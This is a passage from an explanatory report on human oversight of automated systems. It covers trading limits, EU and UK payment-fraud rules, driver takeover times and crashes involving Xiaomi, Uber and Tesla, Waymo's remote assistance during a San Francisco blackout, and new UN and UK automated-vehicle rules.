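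That cap is still almost 70 times what the trader meant to sell. Hard limits must allow the largest legitimate trade, so they stop only very large errors. If the trader had entered $580 million instead of $58 million, the order would have been under the new cap, and catching it would again have depended on other limits or on somebody reading a warning.

Limits can also go out of date. Citigroup had a control that suspended trading in a stock after a 5% price move. In March 2020, when the pandemic made prices more volatile, the bank raised the threshold to 15%, and nobody reviewed the change for two years. At 5%, the control would have suspended more of the mistaken orders. A person can review such a setting in an afternoon, on any day, which is a better use of their time than monitoring orders in real time.

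### What regulators have found about oversight and AI

The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined ten firms that trade with their own money. All ten had adequate checks before orders left the firm, and their self-assessments had improved since 2018. The weaknesses were mostly in human oversight. Some firms hadn't recorded who was responsible for the controls, and some compliance staff didn't understand how the controls worked. In some cases, a few employees had to handle many alerts about possible market abuse.

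An opinion article on the CFA Institute's *When AI Trades, Who Is Responsible?* (2026) cites this review as evidence of persistent weaknesses across the industry. That overstates the findings from a sample of ten firms with adequate pre-trade checks. The article's main argument, which is stronger, is that when an AI system trades within limits, the decision that matters is the design of the system, so the people who set and approve the limits should answer for the results. Its example is a portfolio that slowly becomes too concentrated although no single trade breaks a limit. A person reviewing trades one at a time would probably miss that too, but a monthly review of the whole portfolio could catch it.

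ESMA is mainly concerned with AI models that predict prices or suggest trades, which conventional software then carries out, often with no human involvement. It tells firms to account for these models when setting their limits. It also warns that small adjustments to a model can add up to a major untested change, and suggests retesting after retraining. Knight's code wasn't retrained, and the firm could have found its fault by comparing eight servers. But a retrained model can behave differently even when every server holds the correct version.

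Having a trader authorise orders doesn't exempt a firm from these rules. ESMA considers trading algorithmic if software has chosen the price, timing or quantity, though it notes that some firms may argue that a trader's authorisation means it isn't. The Citigroup case supports ESMA's position, since a person clicked through two separate confirmations.

### Instant payments in the EU

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/886* gives banks ten seconds to complete an instant payment in euros, at any hour of any day, starting when the payer's bank receives the order. In that time, the recipient's bank must make the money available and confirm that it has done so. As a safe fallback, if the payer's bank gets no confirmation in time, it must restore the payer's account as if the payment had never happened.

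Banks in the euro area have had to receive instant payments since 9 January 2025 and send them since 9 October 2025. Banks in EU countries with other currencies, such as Sweden and Poland, must receive them from 9 January 2027 and send them from 9 July 2027.

Since a bank employee can't investigate a payment in ten seconds, the regulation moves two checks to an earlier point. In the first, the bank must compare the recipient's name with the account number before it lets the customer authorise the payment. If they don't match, the bank warns the customer that the money may go to somebody else. If they almost match, it shows the customer the name on the account. The ten seconds haven't started yet, so the customer can take an hour to phone the recipient.

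This check is a warning, with the same weakness as the ones at Citigroup. The customer can ignore it, and a fraudster on the phone may have an explanation ready. Customers can also set a maximum amount per payment or per day, which the bank must enforce. This limit stops typing errors that exceed it but protects less well against fraud, because the customer can raise it at any time before placing an order. Businesses that send payments in batches may opt out of the name check, although a false account number in a supplier's record is one of the main risks in corporate treasury.

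The other check concerns sanctions. Many banks used to compare the payer and recipient of every transfer with lists of people whose assets the EU has frozen. This flagged a very large number of payments, most of them harmless. Staff couldn't clear them within the time limit, so banks rejected them. Under the regulation, each bank screens its own customers against these lists at least once a day, and again immediately when new sanctions take effect, instead of screening each instant payment.

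Suppose a bank has a million customers, handles 500,000 instant payments a day, and gets a false match for one name in a thousand. Checking both names on every payment produces 1,000 alerts a day, with less than ten seconds to review each. Checking the bank's customers instead also produces 1,000 alerts at first, but staff can spend several minutes on each and needn't repeat the work until the sanctions list or the customer's details change. However, the new arrangement relies on the other bank to screen its own customers properly, and it covers only asset freezes and similar EU measures, so banks still need other checks for money laundering.

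### The British law that lets banks delay a payment

British law, by contrast, gives banks more time for suspicious payments. Most British bank transfers take seconds. The legal deadline is normally the end of the next business day, according to the RPC, a committee that reviews the government's impact assessments. Since 30 October 2024, a bank has been able to delay a payment beyond that deadline if it has reasonable grounds to suspect that someone other than the payer has acted fraudulently or dishonestly.

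The bank must establish those grounds by the end of the next business day, and must also need the extra time to question the customer or somebody else, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024). The maximum extension is three further business days, according to FIN's *Payment Delay Regulations to take effect on 30 October* (2024). If a customer orders a payment on Monday, the bank must have its grounds by the end of Tuesday and can hold the money until the end of Friday. It may not wait longer than necessary, and it must tell the customer about the delay and cover any resulting interest or charges.

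The law targets scams in which the victim makes the payment willingly, for example after a call from someone posing as the police. The customer has already approved the payment, so asking for approval again achieves little. EMM Legal's *The New Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* quotes a minister who said the delay would help banks "break the fraudster's spell". During the delay, a bank employee can spend half an hour on the phone with the victim or ask the police to call, and the victim may talk to a relative.

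A bank deciding whether to hold a payment faces the same choice as the Electric Elves office agents did when deciding whether to postpone a meeting to wait for an answer, and the decision depends on the same quantities. Suppose a bank holds payments averaging £5,000, one in ten is fraudulent, and its staff persuade 60% of the victims to cancel. Each hold then prevents £300 of loss on average. That justifies a day's delay for most payments, but perhaps not for a house deposit if the buyer will lose the house when the money is late. If only one held payment in 200 is fraudulent, the benefit falls to £15 and the bank will mostly annoy honest customers.

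The extra days help only if software stops the payment before it leaves the bank, which it must do within seconds. A fraudulent payment that the software misses arrives almost at once, and the law does nothing to bring it back. A person then decides whether to release a held payment, so if nobody has reviewed it yet, the money is still in the customer's account.

British banks also have a financial reason to use their power to hold payments. Since 7 October 2024, they have had to reimburse most individual victims of these scams up to £85,000, with the sending and receiving banks each paying half. Under the EU's instant payments regulation, a bank that carries out the name check correctly isn't liable if the customer ignores the warning and pays the wrong account. The British rule places more of the loss on the banks, which can hold a payment and investigate it, while the EU rule leaves it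 with a customer who may still be on the phone to the fraudster.

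## Cars that hand control back to a driver

A car on a motorway can't wait days for a person to review a decision, as a bank can when it holds a suspicious payment while its staff phone the customer. When the car's software can't handle a situation, it usually relies on a driver who may have had nothing to do for several minutes. How well this works depends on how early the car warns the driver and what it does if the driver doesn't respond.

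### Driver assistance and conditional automation

The engineering body SAE International divides driving automation into levels. At level 2, which this section calls driver assistance, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road constantly and intervene without waiting for a warning. Tesla's Autopilot is a level 2 system. At level 3, conditional automation, the software monitors the road, and the driver may read or watch a film until the car issues a takeover request.

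Level 2 is far more common than level 3. About 70% of new passenger cars in China have level 2, according to Xinhua's *China issues mandatory standard for combined driver assistance systems* (2026). China granted its first level 3 permits only in December 2025, for two models on designated roads, according to Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety*.

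A level 2 driver is supposed to be watching the road, so the decision window opens when a hazard comes into view, whether or not the software notices it. A level 3 driver may be looking at a screen, so the window opens only when the car issues a takeover request. A level 2 driver who looks away needs as much warning as a level 3 driver, but the car is not designed to give it. UN rules on driver assistance, published on EUR-Lex, still leave responsibility with that driver, because the system never takes over the whole task.

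### How long a takeover takes

Takeover time runs from the request, or from a critical event on the road, to the driver's first steering or braking. Suppose a driver is reading a phone when the car sounds an alarm because the lane ahead is closed. The driver has to:

1. perceive the alarm and look up;
2. understand that the lane is closed;
3. decide to brake, because a lorry is blocking the next lane;
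4. put down the phone and move hands and feet to the controls;
5. press the brake.

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) is the largest synthesis of the early research. It covers 520 mean or median takeover times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The average was 2.72 seconds, and the individual means ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

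They also compared pairs of conditions within the same studies:

| Condition | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Warning by light or text alone, compared with sound | +1.4 seconds* |
| More time available before the danger | +1.35 seconds |
| Holding a phone or other device | +1.3 seconds |
| Eyes closed beforehand | +1.2 seconds* |
| First takeover, compared with the second | +1.0 second |
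| Other traffic nearby | +0.5 seconds* |
| Watching or reading something without holding it | +0.3 seconds |

*Based on five or fewer studies.

Drivers take longer to resume control when the car gives them more time. The 19.79-second average came from an experiment in which the car counted down from 60 seconds, so those drivers had no reason to hurry. With time to spare, people check their mirrors and adjust their seat before they take the wheel, so a long takeover time can be a sign of care. In some studies, drivers with little warning responded quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard, so a short takeover time may reflect a panicked reaction to an emergency.

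### Why the average misleads

Takeover times have a long tail, meaning that a few drivers take much longer than the rest. Suppose the times follow a lognormal distribution, which has such a tail, with a mean of 2.7 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.3 seconds. About one driver in 17 would then need more than 5 seconds, and about one in 100 would need more than 7. If a manufacturer's cars made 10,000 takeover requests a day and gave 7 seconds' warning, about 100 drivers a day would not touch the controls in time.

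The worst cases may be worse than reported. Some studies' averages left out drivers who never reacted, and a driver who has fallen asleep may not respond to any warning. Zhang and colleagues say their results can't show how much warning is safe.

Nearly all the studies used driving simulators, and only five used a real car. A crash in a simulator hurts nobody, so participants may respond less urgently than they would on a road. But they also know the experiment is about automated driving, and most studies tested the same people more than once, both of which make them respond faster. The comparisons in the table are therefore more trustworthy than the exact times in seconds.

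Road data don't settle the matter. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of the later research, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) calculate an average takeover time of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers that four manufacturers reported. Unlike level 3 customers, those drivers were probably professionals testing the cars and already watching the road.

### How much warning a driver needs

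Zhang and colleagues summarise two earlier reviews that estimated how long a driver needs to take back control. In 2015, Radlmayr and Bengler judged that less than 7 seconds was too little for a fully distracted driver. In 2017, Walch and colleagues concluded that 10 seconds seemed adequate, though it depended on the driver and the situation. Recommendations from the experiments that Liang and colleagues list range from 5 to 15 seconds.

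Liang and colleagues propose a measure they call the takeover buffer, which is the warning time minus the takeover time. With 7 seconds of warning, a driver who responds in 3 seconds has a buffer of 4 seconds, while one who needs 8 has a buffer of minus 1. The buffer is useful because takeover time ends when the driver first touches the controls, and the driver still has to avoid the obstacle after that. A driver who brakes hard from 120 km/h takes about another 4 seconds to stop.

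They recommend a small positive buffer, since drivers may dismiss a very early request as a false alarm. That is hard to achieve with one fixed warning time, because a warning that gives the average driver a small buffer leaves the slowest drivers too little time to respond. They therefore favour warnings that adapt to the driver and the road. For example, a car could give a driver watching a film more time than one looking ahead.

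Warning time also depends on how far ahead the car can detect objects. At 120 km/h, a car travels 333 metres in ten seconds. An industry insider quoted in KrASIA's *Three dead in SU7 crash* said that a common type of camera-based system detects objects up to about 100 metres away and becomes much less reliable beyond 60. At that speed, the car covers 100 metres in three seconds. A car with this system can give ten seconds' notice of a motorway exit on its map, but not of an unexpected obstacle, so it has to brake for the obstacle by itself.

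### UN Regulation 157: ten seconds, then a stop

UN Regulation 157 sets approval rules for level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. It took effect in January 2021, and the United Nations (2020) treaty record lists 57 parties. It originally limited these systems to 60 km/h. Amendments that took effect in January 2023 raised the limit to 130 km/h and added rules for changing lanes, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157*.

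When the system reaches its limits, it issues a "transition demand" and keeps driving. If the driver doesn't respond, it escalates the warning. It must normally wait at least ten seconds before starting a "minimum risk manoeuvre", in which it switches on the hazard lights and slows to a stop. It may start sooner after a severe failure. If a collision is imminent, the car must brake or swerve without waiting for the driver.

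For a planned event, such as the end of the permitted stretch of road, the car must issue the demand early enough to stop before it gets there. At 130 km/h, it covers 361 metres in the ten seconds after the demand, then another 163 metres if it slows at 4 metres per second squared, so it must begin the handover more than half a kilometre ahead. At the original 60 km/h limit, about 200 metres was enough.

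The ten seconds work much like the 30-minute rule in nuclear plants, except that the driver can override the system at any time. A driver who grabs the wheel in alarm can therefore make things worse.

The regulation also requires the system to monitor whether the driver is available. According to a summary reproduced by MarkLines, the car's screens must stop showing films and games as soon as the system demands a takeover. This does not affect a phone in the driver's hand, which added more than a second to takeover times in the experiments.

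Stopping in a motorway lane is risky, but much safer than letting the system disengage when nobody takes over. A newer rule, UN Regulation 185, also covers cars without a driver.

### The Xiaomi SU7 crash

On the night of 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 hit a concrete barrier on an expressway near Tongling, in eastern China, and caught fire. All three people in it died. The car was using Navigate on Autopilot, a level 2 system, as it approached roadworks that diverted traffic into an oncoming lane.

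Xiaomi published data from the car. ChinaEVHome gives the clock times, and Carscoops the driver's steering and braking.

| Time | What happened | Distance since the warning |
|---|---|---|
| 22:44:24 | At 116 km/h, the car warns of an obstacle and starts to slow down | 0 |
| 22:44:25 | The driver takes over, steers 22 degrees left and presses the brake to 31% | About 32 metres |
| Between 22:44:26 and 22:44:28 | The car hits the barrier at about 97 km/h | About 62 to 121 metres |

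The distances are estimates that assume the car slowed steadily after the takeover, and the timestamps are recorded only in whole seconds. The driver responded in about one second, much faster than the 2.72-second average in the experiments, so a slow takeover didn't cause this crash.

Whether better braking would have prevented the crash depends on how far the car actually was from the barrier at the warning. From 116 km/h, a car needs about 65 metres to stop under hard braking (8 metres per second squared). If the barrier was 121 metres away, a driver who braked fully one second after the warning would have stopped about 24 metres short of it. If it was 62 metres away, the same driver would have hit it at about 85 km/h, and a car that braked fully by itself at the moment of the warning would have hit it at about 25 km/h.

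Automatic emergency braking is supposed to stop the car when the driver doesn't react in time, but TechNode reports that Xiaomi's system didn't respond to barriers, guardrails or traffic cones. Engineers often exclude such objects because they can trigger false braking, and needless hard braking on a motorway is dangerous too. But the exclusion left the driver as the only protection against hitting objects that are common in roadworks.

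TechNode also notes that Chinese guidelines from September 2024 suggested giving drivers at least ten seconds after a warning to take back control. A car at 116 km/h travels 322 metres in that time, several times the distance available. But the car had a level 2 system, which was not required to give the driver that time. The driver was supposed to be watching the road, and Fortune reports that the car had earlier issued alerts because the driver apparently wasn't holding the wheel. An attentive driver might have seen the roadworks before the cameras detected them, though Xiaomi's data can't show how visible they were at night.

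TechNode said that the driver could be held liable for this reason, but Xiaomi's chief executive, Lei Jun, promised that the company would take responsibility. In September 2025, Xiaomi recalled more than 116,000 SU7s over their driver assistance, according to the OECD's *Xiaomi Recalls Over 116,000 SU7 EVs Due to AI Driving Assist* (2025).

### China's rules after the crash

The crash prompted Chinese regulators to tighten the rules for driver assistance. In July 2026, they issued a mandatory standard for level 2 systems, effective 1 January 2027. Xinhua reports that it sets minimum requirements for what the systems can do, what data they record, how they interact with drivers, and how manufacturers train users. Internet Info Agency's *Draft Mandatory National Standard for Level 2 ADAS Released* (2026) describes an April draft that kept the driver in the primary role whenever the system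 was running.

A separate mandatory standard for levels 3 and 4 takes effect on 1 July 2027. Global Times reports that it requires a system to drive at least as safely as a competent and attentive person. A level 3 car must also monitor whether its driver is ready to take over, according to Qazinform's *China releases safety standards for autonomous vehicles*. As of early December 2026, neither mandatory standard is in force.

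China's Supreme People's Court issued guidance on liability in September 2026, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an unofficial guide compiled with the help of language models. Under the guidance, if a defect in a driver-assistance car and the driver's fault together cause a crash, victims can seek compensation from both the driver and the manufacturer or seller. Courts can also order companies to hand over complete data from the car. This matters because in the Xiaomi case, the public depended on what the manufacturer chose to publish.

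A draft revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law would go further for cars at level 3 and above. If such a car broke a traffic rule while driving itself, the manufacturer or importer would be held responsible unless it could prove that the automated driving was unrelated to the violation. Cars with only driver assistance would remain under the ordinary rules. Public comment on the draft closed in September, and it had not become law as of late November.

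### Uber's test car in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night. The car, a Volvo with Uber's experimental driving system, had a paid operator, Rafaela Vasquez, in the driver's seat to supervise it. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) is the US National Transportation Safety Board's account of the crash.

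The car was travelling at 45 mph. Its system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, about 110 metres away, but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. It recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, Smart Cities Dive reports. By then she was about 24 metres away, roughly the distance a car needs to stop from 45 mph under hard braking. Immediate full braking would at least have made the impact much slower. But Uber had designed the system not to brake in an emergency once it judged a crash unavoidable, and relied on the operator instead.

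Vasquez was looking down towards a phone until about one second before impact. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. A reaction of about one second is fast, as it was in the Xiaomi crash, but almost no time was left for a decision when she looked up.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road. The contributing factors it named included Uber's poor risk assessment, its weak supervision of operators, Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. Uber had also switched off Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking without fully replacing them. Five months before the crash, it had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, according to Streetsblog USA.

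The NTSB doesn't assign legal liability. In 2019, a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, which had already settled with members of Herzberg's family, but in 2020 a grand jury indicted the operator, Vasquez, for negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

### The moral crumple zone

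In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that the person closest to an automated system can protect the system and its makers by absorbing the blame for its failures. The term "moral crumple zone" comes from the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. Early accounts of Three Mile Island, one of Elish's cases, focused on the operators' mistakes rather than on the confusing control room where they worked.

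The Tempe crash seems to fit this pattern. Uber decided how the car would brake, how many people would sit in it and how closely to supervise them, but only the operator was convicted of a crime. The NTSB described the operator's long periods of looking away as "a typical effect of automation complacency", which Uber hadn't adequately recognised or countered. Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" described this problem.

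But an inattentive driver also bears fault. Watching the road was Vasquez's job, and her steering wheel and brake worked throughout. The NTSB ruled out fatigue, impairment and inexperience, and found that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard from 45 mph stops in about 55 metres, half the distance at which the car first detected Herzberg.

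These findings are compatible. Vasquez could have prevented the death, and Uber could have predicted that someone in that position would eventually stop watching. Elish's idea describes how the penalties fell better than it describes Vasquez's conduct. It would apply more strongly to a driver whose first chance to notice a hazard was a warning two seconds before impact. Whether the Xiaomi driver was closer to that case or to Vasquez's depends on how early the roadworks were visible.

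### Benavides v. Tesla

An American jury in a civil case can divide responsibility between a driver and a manufacturer by percentage. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami did this in a case about Tesla's Autopilot.

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S with Autopilot engaged in Key Largo, Florida. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph, past a stop sign and a red light, and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside it. The crash killed Benavides Leon and severely injured Angulo.

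Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a pro-business group that filed a brief supporting Tesla, notes that McGee admitted to looking down, reaching for his phone, speeding and disregarding traffic signals. Tesla also said his foot was on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's speed control. At 62 mph, a car covers about 55 metres in two seconds, so even a brief search for a phone is dangerous.

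The jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee, who had already settled with the plaintiffs, and 33% to Tesla. It valued the plaintiffs' losses at about $129 million, of which Tesla's share was $42.6 million. It also imposed $200 million in punitive damages on Tesla alone, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million. According to Insurance Journal, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, holding that the evidence "more than supports" it.

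Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. It argues that McGee's recklessness caused the crash and that the car had no defect. The plaintiffs reply that Tesla misled McGee about Autopilot's safety and that defects in the car contributed (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). Their argument about marketing connects the two kinds of fault. If Tesla's claims led McGee to believe that the car would stop by itself, Tesla is responsible for some of his inattention. That would still not excuse a driver who knew he had to watch the road.

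The punitive damages look more vulnerable than the finding of fault. The Washington Legal Foundation argues that Florida allows them only for intentional misconduct or gross negligence, and that Tesla met industry standards, warned drivers and kept improving its safeguards. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) objects to any duty to adopt features that are not standard in the industry. The weakness in both arguments is that a whole industry can underestimate how often drivers stop watching. An association of plaintiffs' lawyers contends that such awards push companies to build safer products.

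The amount of punitive damages is also in dispute. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to cancel the verdict, or at least to limit punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026). The $200 million in punitive damages is 4.7 times Tesla's share of the compensation but about 1.6 times the full $129 million, so whether it exceeds that limit could depend on which figure the court uses. Three times Tesla's share would be about $128 million. The Washington Legal Foundation argues for a ratio of one to one.

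On 9 November 2026, Tesla was still asking the court to throw out the verdict (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). If the judges strike out only the punitive damages, Tesla will owe $42.6 million and the jury's division of fault will stand.

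## Driverless cars and remote assistance

A driverless taxi has nobody on board who can take over, so a takeover warning would be useless. SAE International classifies such a car as level 4, meaning that the software does all the driving within a limited area or set of conditions and must bring the car to a safe stop by itself if something fails. People still make the decisions that can wait, such as where the cars may operate and whether new software is ready for release, which staff settle before a trip. During a trip, somebody in an office can help with an unusual scene, such as a fallen tree blocking the road, once the car has stopped or slowed.

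A collision in Santa Monica, California, shows this division. A car run by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, braked automatically from 17 mph but still hit a student on foot, who reported minor injuries. The NTSB says that a Waymo agent in Michigan then called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb. There was enough time for a person to do both, but even someone watching the whole trip from Michigan could hardly have braked sooner, because a car at 17 mph covers 7.6 metres in a second.

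### Remote assistance and remote driving

In remote assistance, a person responds to requests for help from the car's software. The software might send pictures of a blocked lane and request a path around it, but the software still steers and brakes, and it can reject the suggested path. In remote driving, a person at another location controls the steering, accelerator and brakes over a mobile connection.

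Early in 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven American companies how they use remote staff. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries, replied that its staff can only advise. If nobody answers a lorry's request, the lorry must stay safe, for example by pulling off the motorway. Tesla allows remote driving as a last resort, to move a car out of an awkward position. Its staff can take control only when the car is stopped or nearly stopped, and can drive it at up to 10 mph. Waymo has a tool that moves a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph, but as of February 2026 had used it only in training.

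Delay affects remote driving twice, because the picture reaches the person late and the command then reaches the car late. With a delay of 250 milliseconds each way, a car at 30 mph travels 6.7 metres during the two delays, and further while the person reacts. At 10 mph, it travels 2.2 metres during the delays, which helps explain Tesla's speed limit.

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, the report that Markey's office wrote from the replies, cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. It acknowledges that no research has found such a threshold for remote assistance, but criticises Waymo because messages take longer to reach its staff abroad. The extra delay matters less than the report implies, because a quarter of a second makes little difference to a stationary car waiting for advice, though the scene can change during the several seconds a person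 needs to answer. The report's complaint about secrecy is stronger, since all seven companies refused to say how often their staff intervene, and Tesla, which does allow remote driving, gave no figures for delay.

### Seventy people for 3,000 cars

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) says that about 70 remote agents are on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. About half are in the Philippines. The rest, including everyone certified for the most complex work, are in the United States.

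That is one person for every 43 cars, although Waymo declined to give an official ratio. The load on each person could be lighter, because some cars are parked or charging. It could also be heavier for some kinds of question, because agents may answer only the kinds they are certified for.

The staffing also limits how much help the cars can get. Having seventy people on duty at all times provides 11,760 hours of staff time a week, and Waymo gives about 400,000 rides a week, so each ride gets an average of about 106 seconds. If an answer takes 20 seconds, agents could give an average of at most five per ride, and probably far fewer, since they also spend time waiting for requests. Waymo says in its letter to Markey that replies take seconds on average and that the software resolves the vast majority of its questions before an agent answers.

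### A wrong answer about a school bus

On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car sent a remote agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" and the agent answered "No". The car then drove past the bus, which is illegal in Texas. Nobody was hurt. These are preliminary findings from the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

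Markey's report raises the possibility that the agent had no American driving licence, but the agent was in Michigan, not the Philippines. The report also says the agent may have seen an outdated picture. A delay of a fraction of a second is an unlikely explanation, though, because the stop arms were still out when the car passed.

The incident also makes Waymo's distinction between advice and control less reassuring. The software was allowed to reject the agent's answer, but it had stopped, sent the agent a yes-or-no question and then acted on the reply, so in practice the agent made the decision. The car's stop had been correct, and the human check caused the violation it was meant to prevent. We can't tell whether such checks do more good than harm without knowing how often agents correct the software.

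### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes sent a remote agent a request to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the company adopted these confirmations out of caution early in its service, and that they had worked in smaller power cuts.

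Waymo (2026) gave this timeline in a filing to California's Public Utilities Commission:

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| From noon | Some traffic lights fail. Waymo's cars cross the junctions without notable problems. |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo begins returning cars to the depot because its own facilities are losing power. |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise well above normal. Replies slow down, and some cars wait at dark junctions. |
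| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service and hurries to get cars parked or back to the depot. |
| Next day | Service resumes, except where the power is still out. |

Even an easy workload can turn into a queue. In an invented example, ten agents each need 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 20 a minute. On a normal day, an average of ten requests arrive each minute. If the cars run into trouble independently, more than 20 requests will arrive in a minute only about once in ten hours, and the agents will catch up almost immediately.

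A power cut causes many cars to request help with the same problem at once. If 25 requests arrive each minute, the backlog grows by five a minute. After half an hour, 150 cars are waiting, and a new request takes seven and a half minutes to reach an agent. If requests then fall back to ten a minute, clearing the backlog takes another 15 minutes. In this example, the capacity condition V × L ≤ C held for the day as a whole but failed for half an hour.

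Two features of the real system probably made the queue worse. The software normally resolves most questions before anyone replies, but cars that asked about a dark junction waited for an answer. The waiting cars also held up traffic. Bryant Walker Smith, writing for Stanford CIS, a law school research centre, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so agents might have had to free particular cars first. They won't necessarily do that if they take requests in order of arrival.

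Waymo has not published the number of requests, but it may not have been very large. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. If every crossing had needed a 20-second answer, the answers would have taken about 39 hours of work, which 70 people could do in 33 minutes. The backlog therefore suggests that many requests came at once, that few agents were free and certified to answer them, or that each answer took much longer than usual.

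### What the delay cost the city

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. SFCTA, the city's transportation authority, wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but that figure counts stops, including those in ordinary traffic, and some cars stopped more than once. Waymo emphasises that over 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. That percentage doesn't measure disruption, since a car that blocked a junction for 40 minutes could count the same as one that waited for two minutes.

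According to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA), people had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand. At least three cars directly hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire.

City staff had trouble telling Waymo about this. They called its hotline for emergency services 31 times, and one caller spent 53 minutes on hold, according to The Voice of San Francisco. The power cut had therefore created a second queue, of people who knew which cars most urgently needed to move.

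Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of self-driving cars, called the event an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars, according to Fortune (2025). The timeline supports this. Waymo had about five hours between the first dark signals and the surge to prepare or take cars off the road, although no one could have answered every car promptly at half past five. In its defence, Waymo told city officials that the power company's estimates for restoring service had been too optimistic, and that it wanted passengers to reach their destinations.

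Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in these requests, and a way to mark an area as blacked out so that cars there send fewer of them. Marking an area sets a limit in advance. One person decides that the lights in a district are out, so agents no longer have to confirm it at each junction, but a mistake in that decision affects every car in the district.

At a state hearing in January 2026, Waymo refused to say how many cars had stalled, calling the number a trade secret, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). It released the figures three weeks later in a filing, where it also argued that the event raised no safety or reliability issue for the commission's new rules. In March, Waymo apologised at a San Francisco city hearing and took full responsibility for the poor communication, but the city has no power to regulate robotaxis,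 which is the state's job.

### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations approved two parallel sets of rules for automated driving, each under a different international agreement. The rules cover cars with and without a person who can take over.

Twelve parties, including the United States, China and the EU, passed the global technical regulation by consensus, with three abstentions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). It does not bind carmakers directly. *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, says each party is expected to start the process of adopting some or all of it into national law, and must give written notice if it decides it can't.

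UN Regulation 185 is not yet in force. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* predicted that it would take effect in about a month, but the formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. The regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object.

Both sets of rules require the software to drive at least as well as a competent and careful person. A carmaker has to meet three main requirements:

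- A *safety management system* is the company's own process for finding and controlling risks, from design through to the end of the product's life. Auditors check it.
- A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk.
- *Monitoring in service* means that the company keeps measuring how its cars perform on the road and reports the results.

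The drafts rely more on safety cases and monitoring than on fixed pass-or-fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*. The San Francisco power cut shows why this could help. One Waymo car at a dark junction would probably have passed a test by stopping, asking for remote assistance and then proceeding. A good safety case would also have to show what happens when hundreds of cars ask in the same hour, and monitoring could reveal that replies were getting slower.

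The disadvantage is that the company writes its own safety case, so a regulator has to notice if an important situation is missing. The ten-second rule in UN Regulation 157, for cars that hand control back to a driver, is cruder but much easier to check.

Under the new rules, a "fallback user" is a person who must be ready to take over the driving. According to *The UN GTR for ADS*, an article by the car security software vendor AUTOCRYPT, the system must check that this person is ready before handing over, and must bring the car to a safe state if they don't respond. The car must therefore be able to stop safely even with a fallback user present.

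In April, SAE proposed that cars with and without a fallback user must both aim to stop in a safe location and obey traffic rules. The proposal, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), would correct draft guidance suggesting that cars without a fallback user could meet a lower standard for the final stop. A car that waits in the middle of a junction for a remote agent would not meet the proposed standard.

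### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

The UN rules cover how safe a car must be, while national law determines who is punished when it drives badly. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a company mainly responsible. The government can authorise a car as self-driving only if it is satisfied that the car can drive safely and legally without a person monitoring it. Each authorised car must have an "authorised self-driving entity", typically the manufacturer or software developer, that is responsible for how the car drives.

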